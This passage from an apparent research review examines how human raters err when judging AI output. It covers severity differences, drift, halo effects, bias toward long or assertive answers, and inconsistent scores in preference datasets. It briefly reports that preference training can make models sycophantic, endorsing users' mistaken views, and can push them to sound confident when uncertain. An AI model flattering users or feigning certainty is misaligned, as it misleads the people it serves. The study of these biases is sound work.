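The gap between A and B varied widely by criterion. B scored 1.40 standard deviations below A on delays, but only 0.13 below on conversation structure, and the two largely agreed on frozen video and on whether sound matched picture. Zhang and Esposito point out that the reviewers disagreed when they had to judge a matter of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and not when they recorded an event. B also reported critical failures, such as dropped sessions, in fewer recordings than A (2.0% compared with 5.0%). Within the same batches, the gap was 2.2 percentage points. No single adjustment for strictness could correct both the index and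 the failure reports.

B's arrival also hid an improvement in the agent. Between early May and August 10, the average index rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. After adjusting for who had scored each batch, Zhang and Esposito estimated a rise of 0.48. B scored 112 of the 260 recordings in the August batch, or 43%, and 43% of 0.79 is 0.34, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.35 difference. Reviewer A's scores alone also rose, so the improvement does not depend on the adjustment.

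The study had only three reviewers, one of whom scored 47 recordings in a single batch, so it cannot establish how large such gaps usually are. The comparison between A and B also depends on their having received equally difficult recordings within each batch. The scores do not show which reviewer was right about pauses, but they do show that raters with the same checklist can differ most on the criteria that leave most to judgment. Chatbot comparisons usually require that kind of judgment too.

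### Translations, summaries and unsafe conversations

Raters in other AI evaluations also differ in severity, more in some groups than in others. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared professional translators who had similar workloads and rated the same number of passages from each translation system. Each translator's average error score was within 20% of the group average for English to German and within 30% for Chinese to English. The researchers did not consider these differences large, and suggested that the wider range for Chinese to English might reflect a harder task, which leaves more room for interpretation.

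Riley and colleagues found that two translators who rated the same texts could produce very different distributions of scores. After looking through the data, they suspected that both were doing the task correctly, but that one called some errors minor that the other called major. Translators seem to keep their own standards from one occasion to the next. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), translators revised existing error markings and changed their own less than other people's, though this might partly reflect reluctance to admit a mistake. They also found errors they had missed the first time, so some of the differences between translators come from what they notice rather than how harshly they judge it.

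Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish examined ratings of AI summaries, which OpenAI had collected in early work on RLHF. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Most had severity estimates near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters also stood out for keeping to the middle of the scale. Adjusting for these effects changed the ranking of the summarizing systems, though the researchers call their analysis a proof of concept.

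Many of these raters gave the top score of 7 often, especially for accuracy and coherence. Either the summaries were good or the raters were using only part of the scale, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. The maximum score also limits how well comparing a rater's scores with each other can cancel out that rater's leniency. If a lenient rater gives 7 to both a good summary and an excellent one, the difference between the scores is zero even though the summaries differ in quality.

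The largest gaps between raters appear in safety judgments. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues used DICES, a public dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of 350 conversations with a chatbot. They took five raters at random, along with 100 conversations, and analyzed six questions, such as whether a conversation contained harmful content, each answered no, unsure or yes. The raters' severities ranged over 2.49 logits, so the rater most ready to report harm had about 12 times the odds of the least ready rater of giving the higher of two neighboring answers (exp(2.49) ≈ 12).

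In this analysis, a higher score means more harm, so a "severe" rater, one who gives low scores, seldom reports harm. Readers who take "severe" to mean strict about safety would get the result backwards.

Pairs of these raters gave identical answers only 28% to 63% of the time, yet each rater applied a personal standard fairly consistently, so carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement. The model requires the six questions to measure a single quality, which they did not, so one severity number per person is a simplification. Niu and colleagues also note that raters may have legitimately different ideas of harm, so the disagreement is not necessarily an error.

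Large differences between raters may be avoidable. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found large rater effects to be uncommon in major educational tests, which employ large pools of highly trained raters, many of them long-term. They warn that AI projects often have smaller groups of less experienced and less motivated raters, in which a few unusual raters can have more influence.

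### Drift and repetitive labeling

There is less evidence about changes over time. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students, all native Setswana speakers, as they labeled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. After a training round, the students labeled seven batches of 500. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the steepest drop between the fourth and fifth. Overall agreement was 0.76, which is excellent by a common convention, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the decline.

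The researchers also looked for "autopilot" labeling, in which someone repeats a label without much thought. On average, the annotators gave the same label 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row at the start and between 1.7 and 1.9 times in the last two batches. The increase was consistent in two of the three annotators and weaker in the third.

Longer runs are only weak evidence of fatigue. Randomly ordered labels in the proportions of the finished dataset would have an average run of about 1.6, which is between the early and late figures. Runs would also lengthen if later batches contained more neutral tweets, or if an annotator began to use "neutral" more readily, which would be a change in standards rather than inattention.

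Working faster did not seem to cause the drop in agreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to less than 9 by the sixth batch, but the largest increase in speed came early, while agreement was still high. Tweet length also made little difference.

Agreement depended much more on how far apart in time the three annotators labeled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labeled a tweet within a minute and 0.65 when they labeled it more than a day apart. Each person's standards may have shifted from day to day. But the long delays occurred mainly in the later batches, some of which coincided with student deadlines, so the effect of time apart is hard to separate from the effects of tiredness and pressure. People who label the same tweet in the same minute may also be sitting together and talking, even if the software hides their answers from one another.

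With three annotators, one or two people's habits can produce most of such a trend. Falling agreement shows that somebody's standards or attention changed, but not whose. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) advises monitoring raters' severity because it can drift. One way is to mix in responses a rater has already scored, without warning, and see whether the rater scores them differently.

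The difference between the reviewers of the AI interviewer was steadier. B was stricter than A in all nine batches they shared, by 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations. The gap varied by more than chance would explain, but it did not steadily grow or shrink. As Zhang and Esposito acknowledge, this comparison cannot detect drift that both reviewers share. If both had become more lenient at the same rate, the gap would have stayed the same and the agent would have appeared to improve.

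### Whether pairwise comparison makes the problem obsolete

Reward models usually learn from choices, and severity cancels in a choice, so differences in raters' severity largely stop mattering, though other differences between raters may still matter. Comparison also has practical advantages. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) estimates that choosing the better translation costs about a third less than marking every error.

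Their experiment also shows how much disagreement remains. Professional translators evaluated pairs of machine translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, or choosing the better of two without marking errors. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways. The researchers converted each person's results to a verdict of better, worse or equal, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

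| Method | Alpha, Chinese to English | Alpha, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Choosing the better translation | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Marking errors side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Raters agreed only slightly more when they chose directly between two translations, probably because differences in severity had already canceled in the top row, where each verdict compared two scores from the same person. The remaining disagreement was about which translation was better. Some of it was unavoidable because the researchers deliberately chose systems of similar quality.

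Seeing both translations side by side reduced one kind of inconsistency. When the same error appeared in both, translators who saw one translation at a time marked it in the same place only 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. Translators who saw both together did so 68% and 79% of the time. Those who marked errors side by side also agreed more than those who only chose a winner. Song and colleagues suggest that choosing without marking errors makes people weigh accuracy, style and other qualities at once, so their decisions vary more.

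A rater's tastes also carry over from one comparison to the next. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* describes treating one person's comparisons as dependent as more realistic than treating them as independent. If five annotators make 200 choices each and two of them strongly dislike long answers, that dislike may affect about 400 of the 1,000 choices. With more choices from the same five people, we could estimate their tastes more precisely, but those tastes would be no more typical of users.

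Finally, some decisions need an absolute judgment. The safer of two answers about mixing household chemicals may still be dangerous. A company that wants to know whether its agent has improved since the spring needs a standard that stays the same. It could avoid part of the problem by comparing new recordings with old ones, but someone would still have to decide how many failures are too many.

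## Halo effects and judgments swayed by style

The halo effect is psychologists' term for a single impression influencing judgments of separate qualities. An annotator who likes an answer's tone, for example, may also mark it as more accurate. Separate scores for accuracy, clarity and helpfulness may therefore all reflect the annotator's general impression of the response.

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, after studying how army officers rated their men. Officers tended to think of a man as generally good or generally inferior, and scored his separate qualities to match. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reproduces Thorndike's figures for one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets. Ratings of intelligence correlated 0.51 with ratings of physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. The physique ratings alone could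 therefore predict about a quarter of the variation in the intelligence ratings (0.51² = 0.26), far more than any real link between physique and intelligence is likely to explain.

### Illusory halo and qualities that go together

High correlations between a rater's scores for different qualities don't prove a halo effect, because good qualities often do occur together. A language model that understands a question tends to answer it both accurately and clearly. Psychologists call this real association true halo, and the association that the rater adds illusory halo.

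A rater's tastes can also make scores correlate. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, imagine a football player who likes hearty men and finds brawny men handsome, and a drama student who likes witty men and finds lean men handsome. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, each student's ratings of likability and looks will correlate, even though neither judgment has influenced the other.

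A simple model shows why the size of a correlation is a poor guide. Suppose a rater's scores are

accuracy score = accuracy + g + e1

clarity score = clarity + g + e2

where g is the rater's general impression of the response, and e1 and e2 are random errors. Let accuracy and clarity each have a variance of 1 and a true correlation of 0.3, and let g have a variance of 0.5 and be unrelated to either. If the rater makes no random errors, the two scores correlate at (0.3 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or 0.53. If the rater is careless and each random error has a variance of 1.5, the correlation is 0.8/3, or 0.27. That is below the true value of 0.3, although the halo effect is as strong as before. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* offers this kind of explanation for several studies in which raters' scores correlated less than the real qualities did.

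Correlations between raters' scores may also be a poor guide to how closely the rated qualities are actually related. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes that varied widely in how closely the qualities on show were related. Only extreme differences between the sets reliably changed the correlations in the ratings. Berman and Kenny (1976), in *Correlational bias in observer ratings*, found that people's assumptions about which traits go together biased their ratings by about the same amount whatever the actual correlation was. An annotator who assumes that clear writers know their facts could therefore give correlated scores for clarity and accuracy without particularly liking any response. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, on the grounds that true and illusory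 halo are too hard to separate.

An experiment can isolate a halo effect by keeping a quality fixed while changing the overall impression. Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian teacher who spoke English with a marked accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic. The others saw him act cold and distrustful, saying for instance that he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Students who saw the warm version liked him much more (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale). They also found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing, by about 0.9, 0.75 and 0.7 standard deviations, based on the published test statistics.

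A man who acts warmly may smile more, so the researchers showed the videos without sound to 34 other students. They rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. But a group this small could have missed a moderate difference, and without sound the students could not tell whether he had softened his accent.

The students seemed unaware of the effect. Most of those asked said that how much they liked the teacher had not influenced their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version tended to believe instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Similarly, an annotator who rejects a cold answer as "inaccurate" may be sincere but mistaken about the reason, so asking annotators to explain their choices will not reliably expose a halo effect.

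### Responses shown with the wrong prompt

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, looked for halo effects in judgments of AI responses. The models they used are now old, but the experiments are still among the most informative because they changed one property of the responses and asked raters about another.

The researchers took 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, most of them written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of people on Prolific scored each text's overall quality from 1 to 5. Another group checked it for ten kinds of error, including false statements, self-contradiction, irrelevance and refusal to answer. With quality checks, this produced 4,440 annotations. The researchers measured agreement on 200 pairs of texts with Gwet's AC1, a statistic related to kappa that works better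 when nearly all answers are the same. Agreement ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, which are much easier to spot.

As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired a response with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly reading. They rightly marked the misplaced responses down for relevance and left their scores for repetition unchanged. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though a response written for another prompt is no more likely to be false or to contradict itself. The instructions had told annotators to judge facts "regardless of what the request said" and to look them up on Wikipedia or Google.

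Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which annotators quickly decided a response was bad and then expected to find errors in it. Annotators could also have reported factual errors without this bias. If a description of a two-liter kettle appears under a request about a toaster, an annotator may take it as a false claim about the toaster. This explanation works less well for self-contradiction, unless some annotators thought the question was about contradicting the request.

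The experiment also shows how the layout of a task can link separate judgments. The people who checked for errors also gave overall scores, and their error reports correlated more strongly with those scores than with scores from people who had not seen the list of errors. Hosking and colleagues call this priming, because people who see the list know what to look for. The same pattern would appear if each person based both answers on a single impression.

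When people scored responses without having seen the list, refusals lowered the scores most, while false statements and misreadings of the request lowered them much less. The researchers conclude that overall scores underrepresent factual accuracy. Part of the difference could be a statistical artifact, because annotators agreed least about factual errors, and random labeling mistakes make a label appear less related to the scores than it is.

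### Assertive responses and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the models' style with instructions that annotators could not see. They used one instruction to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", another to be cautious and uncertain, and two more to use simple or complex language. They collected 7,200 annotations of 1,500 responses, using separate groups to judge overall quality, errors and style.

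A model told to sound confident might also make more mistakes, or fewer. To estimate the real error rates, the researchers labeled 300 of the responses themselves. These are the rates of factual errors after removing refusals:

| Tone requested | Errors reported by annotators | Errors reported by the researchers | Annotators' rate ÷ researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
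| None in particular | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |

Annotators reported the fewest errors in assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. Similarly, annotators reported that 8.5% of cautious responses and 2.6% of assertive ones misrepresented the request, while the researchers found this in 14.6% and 19.3%, respectively. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors annotators reported.

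The main weakness is that the researchers served as their own experts. They knew the hypothesis and could see each response's tone, and someone who expects assertive responses to hide errors may search them more closely. The sample was also small, with 300 responses split among five styles, or about 60 of each. The percentages in the table match 6 errors in 48 cautious responses, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. These counts are too small to establish that the assertive responses really contained more errors.

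The conclusion about annotators doesn't depend on that. If the annotators were right about the effect of tone, cautious responses would have about three times as many errors as assertive ones, but the researchers found half as many. The researchers' bias would have to be large to reverse the true order. Still, labels from outsiders who did not know the hypothesis would have made the result much stronger. Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the cautious responses tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong.

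Across all the responses, ratings of overall quality correlated 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and 0.53 with ratings of complexity. Different people rated style and quality, so these correlations cannot come from one person giving the same score twice. But the form labeled the assertiveness question "Persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was. Good answers tend to be persuasive, so some of the correlation with assertiveness comes from the wording. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether assertiveness makes a response seem better or quality makes it seem more assertive. The hidden instructions are better evidence on this point. Responses written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher for quality than ordinary ones, and those written under the cautious instruction scored lowest.

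### When a liking for style is an error

People have good reasons to like confident and detailed answers. Someone trying to remove a stain from a shirt will find a reply full of hedges harder to use, and a longer answer may cover a fabric that a shorter one leaves out. If the developer wants to know what users enjoy, a correlation between assertiveness and perceived quality therefore does not indicate error.

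One way to identify a rating error is to check whether a stylistic feature changes judgments of something it cannot affect. Confidence can make an answer easier to act on, but it doesn't change whether a date in the answer is correct. If annotators are asked to rate only factual accuracy and still score a confident version above a less confident one with the same facts, something other than the facts has influenced them.

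The same idea can help measure how much of a preference rests on mistaken beliefs about accuracy. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, and 70 of 100 annotators prefer the confident one. Another 100 annotators see the same pair with an expert's note confirming that both are correct, and 58 prefer the confident one. The gap between the answers' Bradley-Terry scores falls from 0.85 to 0.32. The 0.53 drop is the part of the preference that came from believing the confident answer was more likely to be right, and the remaining 0.32 is a taste for confidence.

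This test needs one refinement, because a feature can be evidence of accuracy without affecting it. Experts who sound sure may be right more often than those who hesitate, so an annotator who cannot check a claim might sensibly use tone as a clue. But a useful clue should help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and it misleads them if it raises their trust in both equally.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had language models answer multiple-choice and trivia questions and explain their answers. Participants then estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The explanations came in nine versions, which combined three levels of confidence ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am not sure") with three lengths. Each of the 179 participants saw any given question in only one version, but across participants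 each question appeared about equally often in all nine. The answer was the same in every version, so the explanation's wording and length had no effect on whether it was correct.

More confident wording made people more likely to believe the answer. This was a mistake in the experiment, because the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's certainty. When they kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the probability the model had assigned to its answer, participants' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Trusting confident wording is therefore reasonable when it reflects the model's certainty. But annotators normally see only the wording, and rewarding confidence pushes a model toward sounding sure even when it is uncertain.

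### Length

The same experiment gives less reason to prefer long explanations. Long explanations (median lengths of 64 to 115 words) made people more confident in the answer than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones made them more confident than a nine-word statement with no reasoning. The additional text did not help them spot wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a person gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for someone guessing. The chance was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasoning, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

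Most of the participants knew little about the subjects. They answered 51% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with one model's help and 45% with the other's, about what the models scored alone. Specialists might have learned more from the explanations. But annotators often judge answers outside their own field, so they are in much the same position as these participants.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested length in complete answers. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, each about 50 or 100 words long, and the researchers edited them to ensure each contained the intended errors. An answer about coping with stress, for example, recommended ten cups of coffee a day. 377 workers on Mechanical Turk judged 5,280 comparisons. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom the researchers call experts, judged a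 sample of 200.

Wu and Aji converted the choices to Elo ratings, a system from chess that uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A gap of 174 Elo points equals a gap of 1 on the scale used so far.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| About three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
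| About three major errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |

The crowd rated a long answer with several major errors 55 points above a short correct one, which implies that the wrong answer would win 58% of the time, counting ties as half. The experts rated the correct answer well above the wrong one. Doubling the length of a correct answer raised the crowd's rating by 121 points, while removing three major errors from a long answer raised it by only 66.

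The crowd may have cared more about detail than about errors, or may not have noticed the errors. Wu and Aji then had people judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, the crowd gave the correct long answers 1056 points and the correct short ones 963, which implies the long version would win 63% of the time. The experts showed a similar gap (1180 against 1040), but from far fewer comparisons. Neither version contained factual errors, and the researchers defined accuracy as factual correctness and logical consistency, which have nothing to do with length. The comparison was less controlled than the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, because the long and short answers were different texts. Some people may also have given credit for the number of true statements.

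Longer answers do not always win more trust. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators preferred longer responses only until repetition became a problem. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with an analysis and a conclusion from GPT-5, and asked whether the AI was correct. In seven of the problems, the researchers had changed the conclusion to a wrong one and left the reasoning unchanged. The estimated chance of catching the error was 25% for short outputs, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones.

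The peak at medium length could have come from one unusually easy problem, because each problem appeared at only one length and the seven wrong outputs averaged two or three per length. If the peak is real, it may be because short outputs give readers too little to check and long ones tire them. Even the long outputs had no more than 150 words, which is brief for a current chatbot.

Explanations can increase people's confidence much more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Replacing people with model judges does not remove the preference for longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer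 was associated with a rank 1.31 places better.

### Formatting and surface polish

Formatting should be easier to isolate than length, because the words can stay the same. A researcher could show some annotators the steps for removing a wine stain as a numbered list and show others the same steps as a paragraph. Someone removing a stain may find the list easier to follow, so it could reasonably score higher for helpfulness. If it also scored higher for accuracy, that would be a halo effect. The instructions should not draw attention to formatting, as those in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did.

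Wu and Aji's experiment includes a similar test with spelling and grammar. Some of their long answers had no factual errors but contained language mistakes of the kind that English learners make. The crowd's ratings were:

| Version of the answer, about 100 words | Accuracy | Language |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 1056 | 1036 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1028 | 1004 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 991 |

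Spelling mistakes lowered the rating for language by 32 points and the rating for accuracy by 28. Grammatical mistakes lowered them by 45 and 41. The crowd therefore penalized bad English almost as heavily when judging accuracy as when judging language. The differences are small, and bad grammar can make a true statement unclear. But misspelling "breathe" doesn't make advice to breathe deeply any less sound, and a halo effect would produce nearly equal penalties. The workers may have formed one overall verdict and entered it under all three headings.

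Separate questions on one form may thus fail to produce separate judgments. Model judges have a similar problem. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, roughly halved it by having the model score each quality in a separate request.

### Agreement with the user's opinion

AI researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear, for instance by endorsing a user's mistaken opinion. Annotators might favor such responses because they think disagreement is rude, or because they share the opinion and believe the response is right. Agreement with the user might also make a pleasant impression that raises the response's accuracy score, and only this third explanation would be a halo effect.

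Sharma and colleagues (2023), cited by Hosking and colleagues, found that optimizing models for human preferences can make them more sycophantic at the expense of truthfulness. Annotators' choices are therefore a plausible source of the problem, but the finding does not show what motivated those choices. It is also hard to tell from ordinary preference data whether annotators favor agreement itself. An accurate response has to agree with a user who is right, so responses that agree may usually win only because users were usually right.

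The wrong-prompt experiment suggests a cleaner design. Researchers could write one answer explaining that a vegetarian diet can provide enough protein, and show it to some annotators below a question from a user who believes this and to others below a question from a user who doubts it. The facts are the same both times, so the accuracy score should not change. If it is higher below the believer's question, the user's opinion has influenced the annotators. The researchers would also have to ask the annotators what they think about protein, because their own beliefs can also affect the score. Someone who already accepts the claim will probably mark it as accurate below either question.

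The answer would have to avoid phrases such as "you're right", which make sense for only one of the two users. Another version could add that phrase to test whether explicit praise has a separate effect.

Such an experiment might still underestimate how much people like agreement. Annotators usually judge responses to someone else's question, so they are not the ones being contradicted. Someone with an unprofitable business plan has more reason to resent a blunt answer about it than a contractor comparing two replies. Data from sites where people judge answers to their own questions, such as Chatbot Arena, may therefore be more prone to this bias than data from paid annotators.

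## Order, wording and answers without a settled opinion

Some annotators have no existing opinion for a halo effect to distort. Someone who has never treated a wine stain may see no difference between two competent answers about it, but still has to say which is better. Their response may then depend on which answer comes first, how the question is worded, or whether they have to choose an answer or give a score.

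### Opinions that people form when asked

In the extreme case, people answer a question on which they hold no opinion. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues correlated so weakly that many seemed to be answering at random.

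The psychologist Jon Krosnick explained in 1991 why people answer questions they have no opinion on instead of admitting it. They want to be cooperative, they don't want to look ignorant, and they satisfice, which means doing just enough to get by. Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop*, list satisficing among the biases to check for in crowd work, where it saves workers time. One sign that people are answering without an opinion is that the pattern of answers changes sharply when a survey adds "I don't know" as an option. Satisficing can also produce systematic answers, since an annotator could save effort by always choosing the first acceptable response or the longer one.

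Other people have relevant views but no ready-made ranking, so they put one together from whatever comes to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. In a 1971 experiment with Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. They apparently focused on different features when choosing than when pricing.

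The way a question presents its facts can have a similar effect. People make different choices about a medical treatment when they are told it has a "90% survival rate" than when they are told it has a "10% mortality rate", though the two are identical, which is called a framing effect. Hogarth and Einhorn showed in 1992 that people can also reach different conclusions from the same evidence when it arrives in a different order, which is called an order effect.

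### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these patterns in preference data. In most datasets, nobody rates the same item twice, but the researchers found two in which people had rated very similar items.

The first was PRISM, in which 1,500 people from around the world held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants typed an opening message, saw replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The conversation continued with the top-rated model, which then gave two replies to rate at each turn.

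Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of nearly identical prompts from the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. One person wrote "Hello", received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored that same exchange 10, 50 and 100.

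Most of the 136 pairs were not repeats of this kind. According to an appendix, only 65 had both the same prompt and the same response. In the other 71, the person had given different scores to different texts, which is what a rater is supposed to do. Requiring the same model as well left 44 pairs, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers sorted these by hand:

| Category | Pairs | Example | Scores |
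|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An accurate answer about whether people can bury a geocache | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as not reading the reply | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

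The researchers picked all 44 pairs because the scores disagreed, so, as they acknowledge, the sample can't show how common non-attitudes are. The 57% is also a share of pairs of scores, not of individual ratings, and the three scores for the greeting alone make three pairs.

The sorting depended partly on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. They reasoned that nobody has a real preference about a greeting, and all 18 pairs with generic content were classified as non-attitudes. This perfect match follows largely from how they defined the categories, although they present it as evidence that the categories are meaningful.

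Another possible explanation for the greeting scores is that PRISM participants rated replies side by side. A bland greeting might be the worst of four replies on one screen and the best on another. The top score also decided which model the person would talk to next, which gave people a reason to exaggerate differences. Some of the identical replies may have appeared on the same screen, since two replies drawn from one model can have the same wording. Someone who scores a reply relative to the others on the screen has an opinion, but a score out of 100 doesn't capture it well. PRISM records which replies appeared together, so researchers could test this explanation.

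### A median of 56.4% and an overall rate of 19.9%

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall inconsistency rate of 19.9%. The two figures probably describe different sets of pairs, although both could be true of the same set if a few participants had supplied a great many consistent pairs.

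In a robustness check with the same similarity cutoff, the researchers counted 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them were inconsistent. A median of 56.4% fits this larger set well, as does the average difference of 23.7 points that they report alongside the smaller set. In the smaller set, 547 pairs differed by less than 15 points, so the other 136 would have had to differ by about 60 points on average to produce that figure, while the 44 exact repeats differed by 35.

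The larger set of 43,933 pairs appears to consist mostly of replies to the same message on the same screen. PRISM's published totals imply an average of 3.75 replies to each opening message, which makes about 42,000 such pairs. If so, the 54.9% mainly measures how often people scored two models' answers at least 15 points apart. People ordinarily score different answers differently, so this would not be a sign of inconsistency.

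PRISM therefore provides firm evidence only that some people gave the same text very different scores. The analysis does not establish how often that happens, so neither percentage is a firm finding.

### Similar requests with different harm scores

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains no exact repeats. The researchers had 100 people read 150 requests to an AI in random order and score, from 0 to 100, how harmful a helpful answer would be. A language model had written 11 versions of each of 5,692 starting prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. The researchers chose the requests from these versions, taking at most two per starting prompt and favoring the middle of the range.

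Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests, which gave 673 comparisons of one person's two scores. In 240 of these (35.7%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. But they considered only three of the seven pairs equivalent. In the other four, they thought one request was more harmful. For example, one asked for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and the other for a more graphic version with injuries. The percentages in the appendix allow a breakdown of the 240:

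| Type of difference | Number |
|---|---|
| Equivalent requests, 16 to 30 points apart | 35 |
| Equivalent requests, more than 30 points apart | 47 |
| Unequal requests, with the more harmful one scored higher | 106 |
| Unequal requests, with the more harmful one scored lower | 31 |
| Exactly 15 points apart, of any type | about 21 |

In 106 of the 240 cases, people drew the distinction that the researchers thought correct. (The main text defines the categories for unequal requests differently, but that definition would produce far more than 240 differences.) The researchers' category of strong inconsistency contains only the 47 and the 31 cases, which together make up 11.6% of all comparisons.

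Even the equivalent pairs may differ in more than wording. In one pair about a nuclear reactor, the first version asked how to override boron controls "to rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", and the second asked how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. One person scored them 100 and 0, and the average scores were 79.6 and 64.7. This could be a framing effect, but the first version also sounds more like sabotage, and the dataset's designers had deliberately varied how harmful their requests were.

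Another pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app, once by describing a security researcher and once by mentioning the user's own studies. The averages were almost the same, 48.2 and 49.3, but 22% of people scored the two versions more than 30 points apart. A framing effect like the one with survival and mortality rates pushes most people the same way, whereas here individual scores moved far in both directions and canceled out. That looks more like unstable individual judgment than an effect of wording on the group, and averaging over many people would remove most of it.

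Some of the 31 reversals may have been deliberate. The researchers expected a question about objects used for self-injury to seem less harmful when the user added "I want to understand the risks to avoid them". An annotator who suspects the addition is a cover story might rate the question as more harmful. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse, so independent judges would have made this analysis more convincing.

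### Whether consistent annotators are stricter

Unstable answers matter more if they lean in one direction. To find out whether they do, Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms requests into topics, such as self-harm or privacy, and gave each person a score for each topic:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the topic / variance expected in a random selection of the same person's scores

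Variance is the square of the standard deviation. A ratio near 0 means the person scores everything on the topic about the same, and a ratio of 1 means the scores vary as much within the topic as they would in a random selection. People with higher ratios gave lower harm scores (correlation -0.65), which is consistent with the 13-point gap mentioned earlier.

People who score nearly everything as very harmful have less room to contradict themselves, which could produce such a link. The ratio partly corrects for this by dividing by the person's own overall variance. If all of someone's scores are between 90 and 100, both variances are small and the ratio can still be high. The correction fails when someone's scores bunch at the top in only some topics. A person who gives every self-harm request 95 or more, but uses the whole scale elsewhere, will have a very low ratio for self-harm.

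A more basic problem is that scores can vary within a topic for good reasons, particularly when the requests differ in harmfulness by design. Suppose two people score five increasingly harmful requests on each of two topics:

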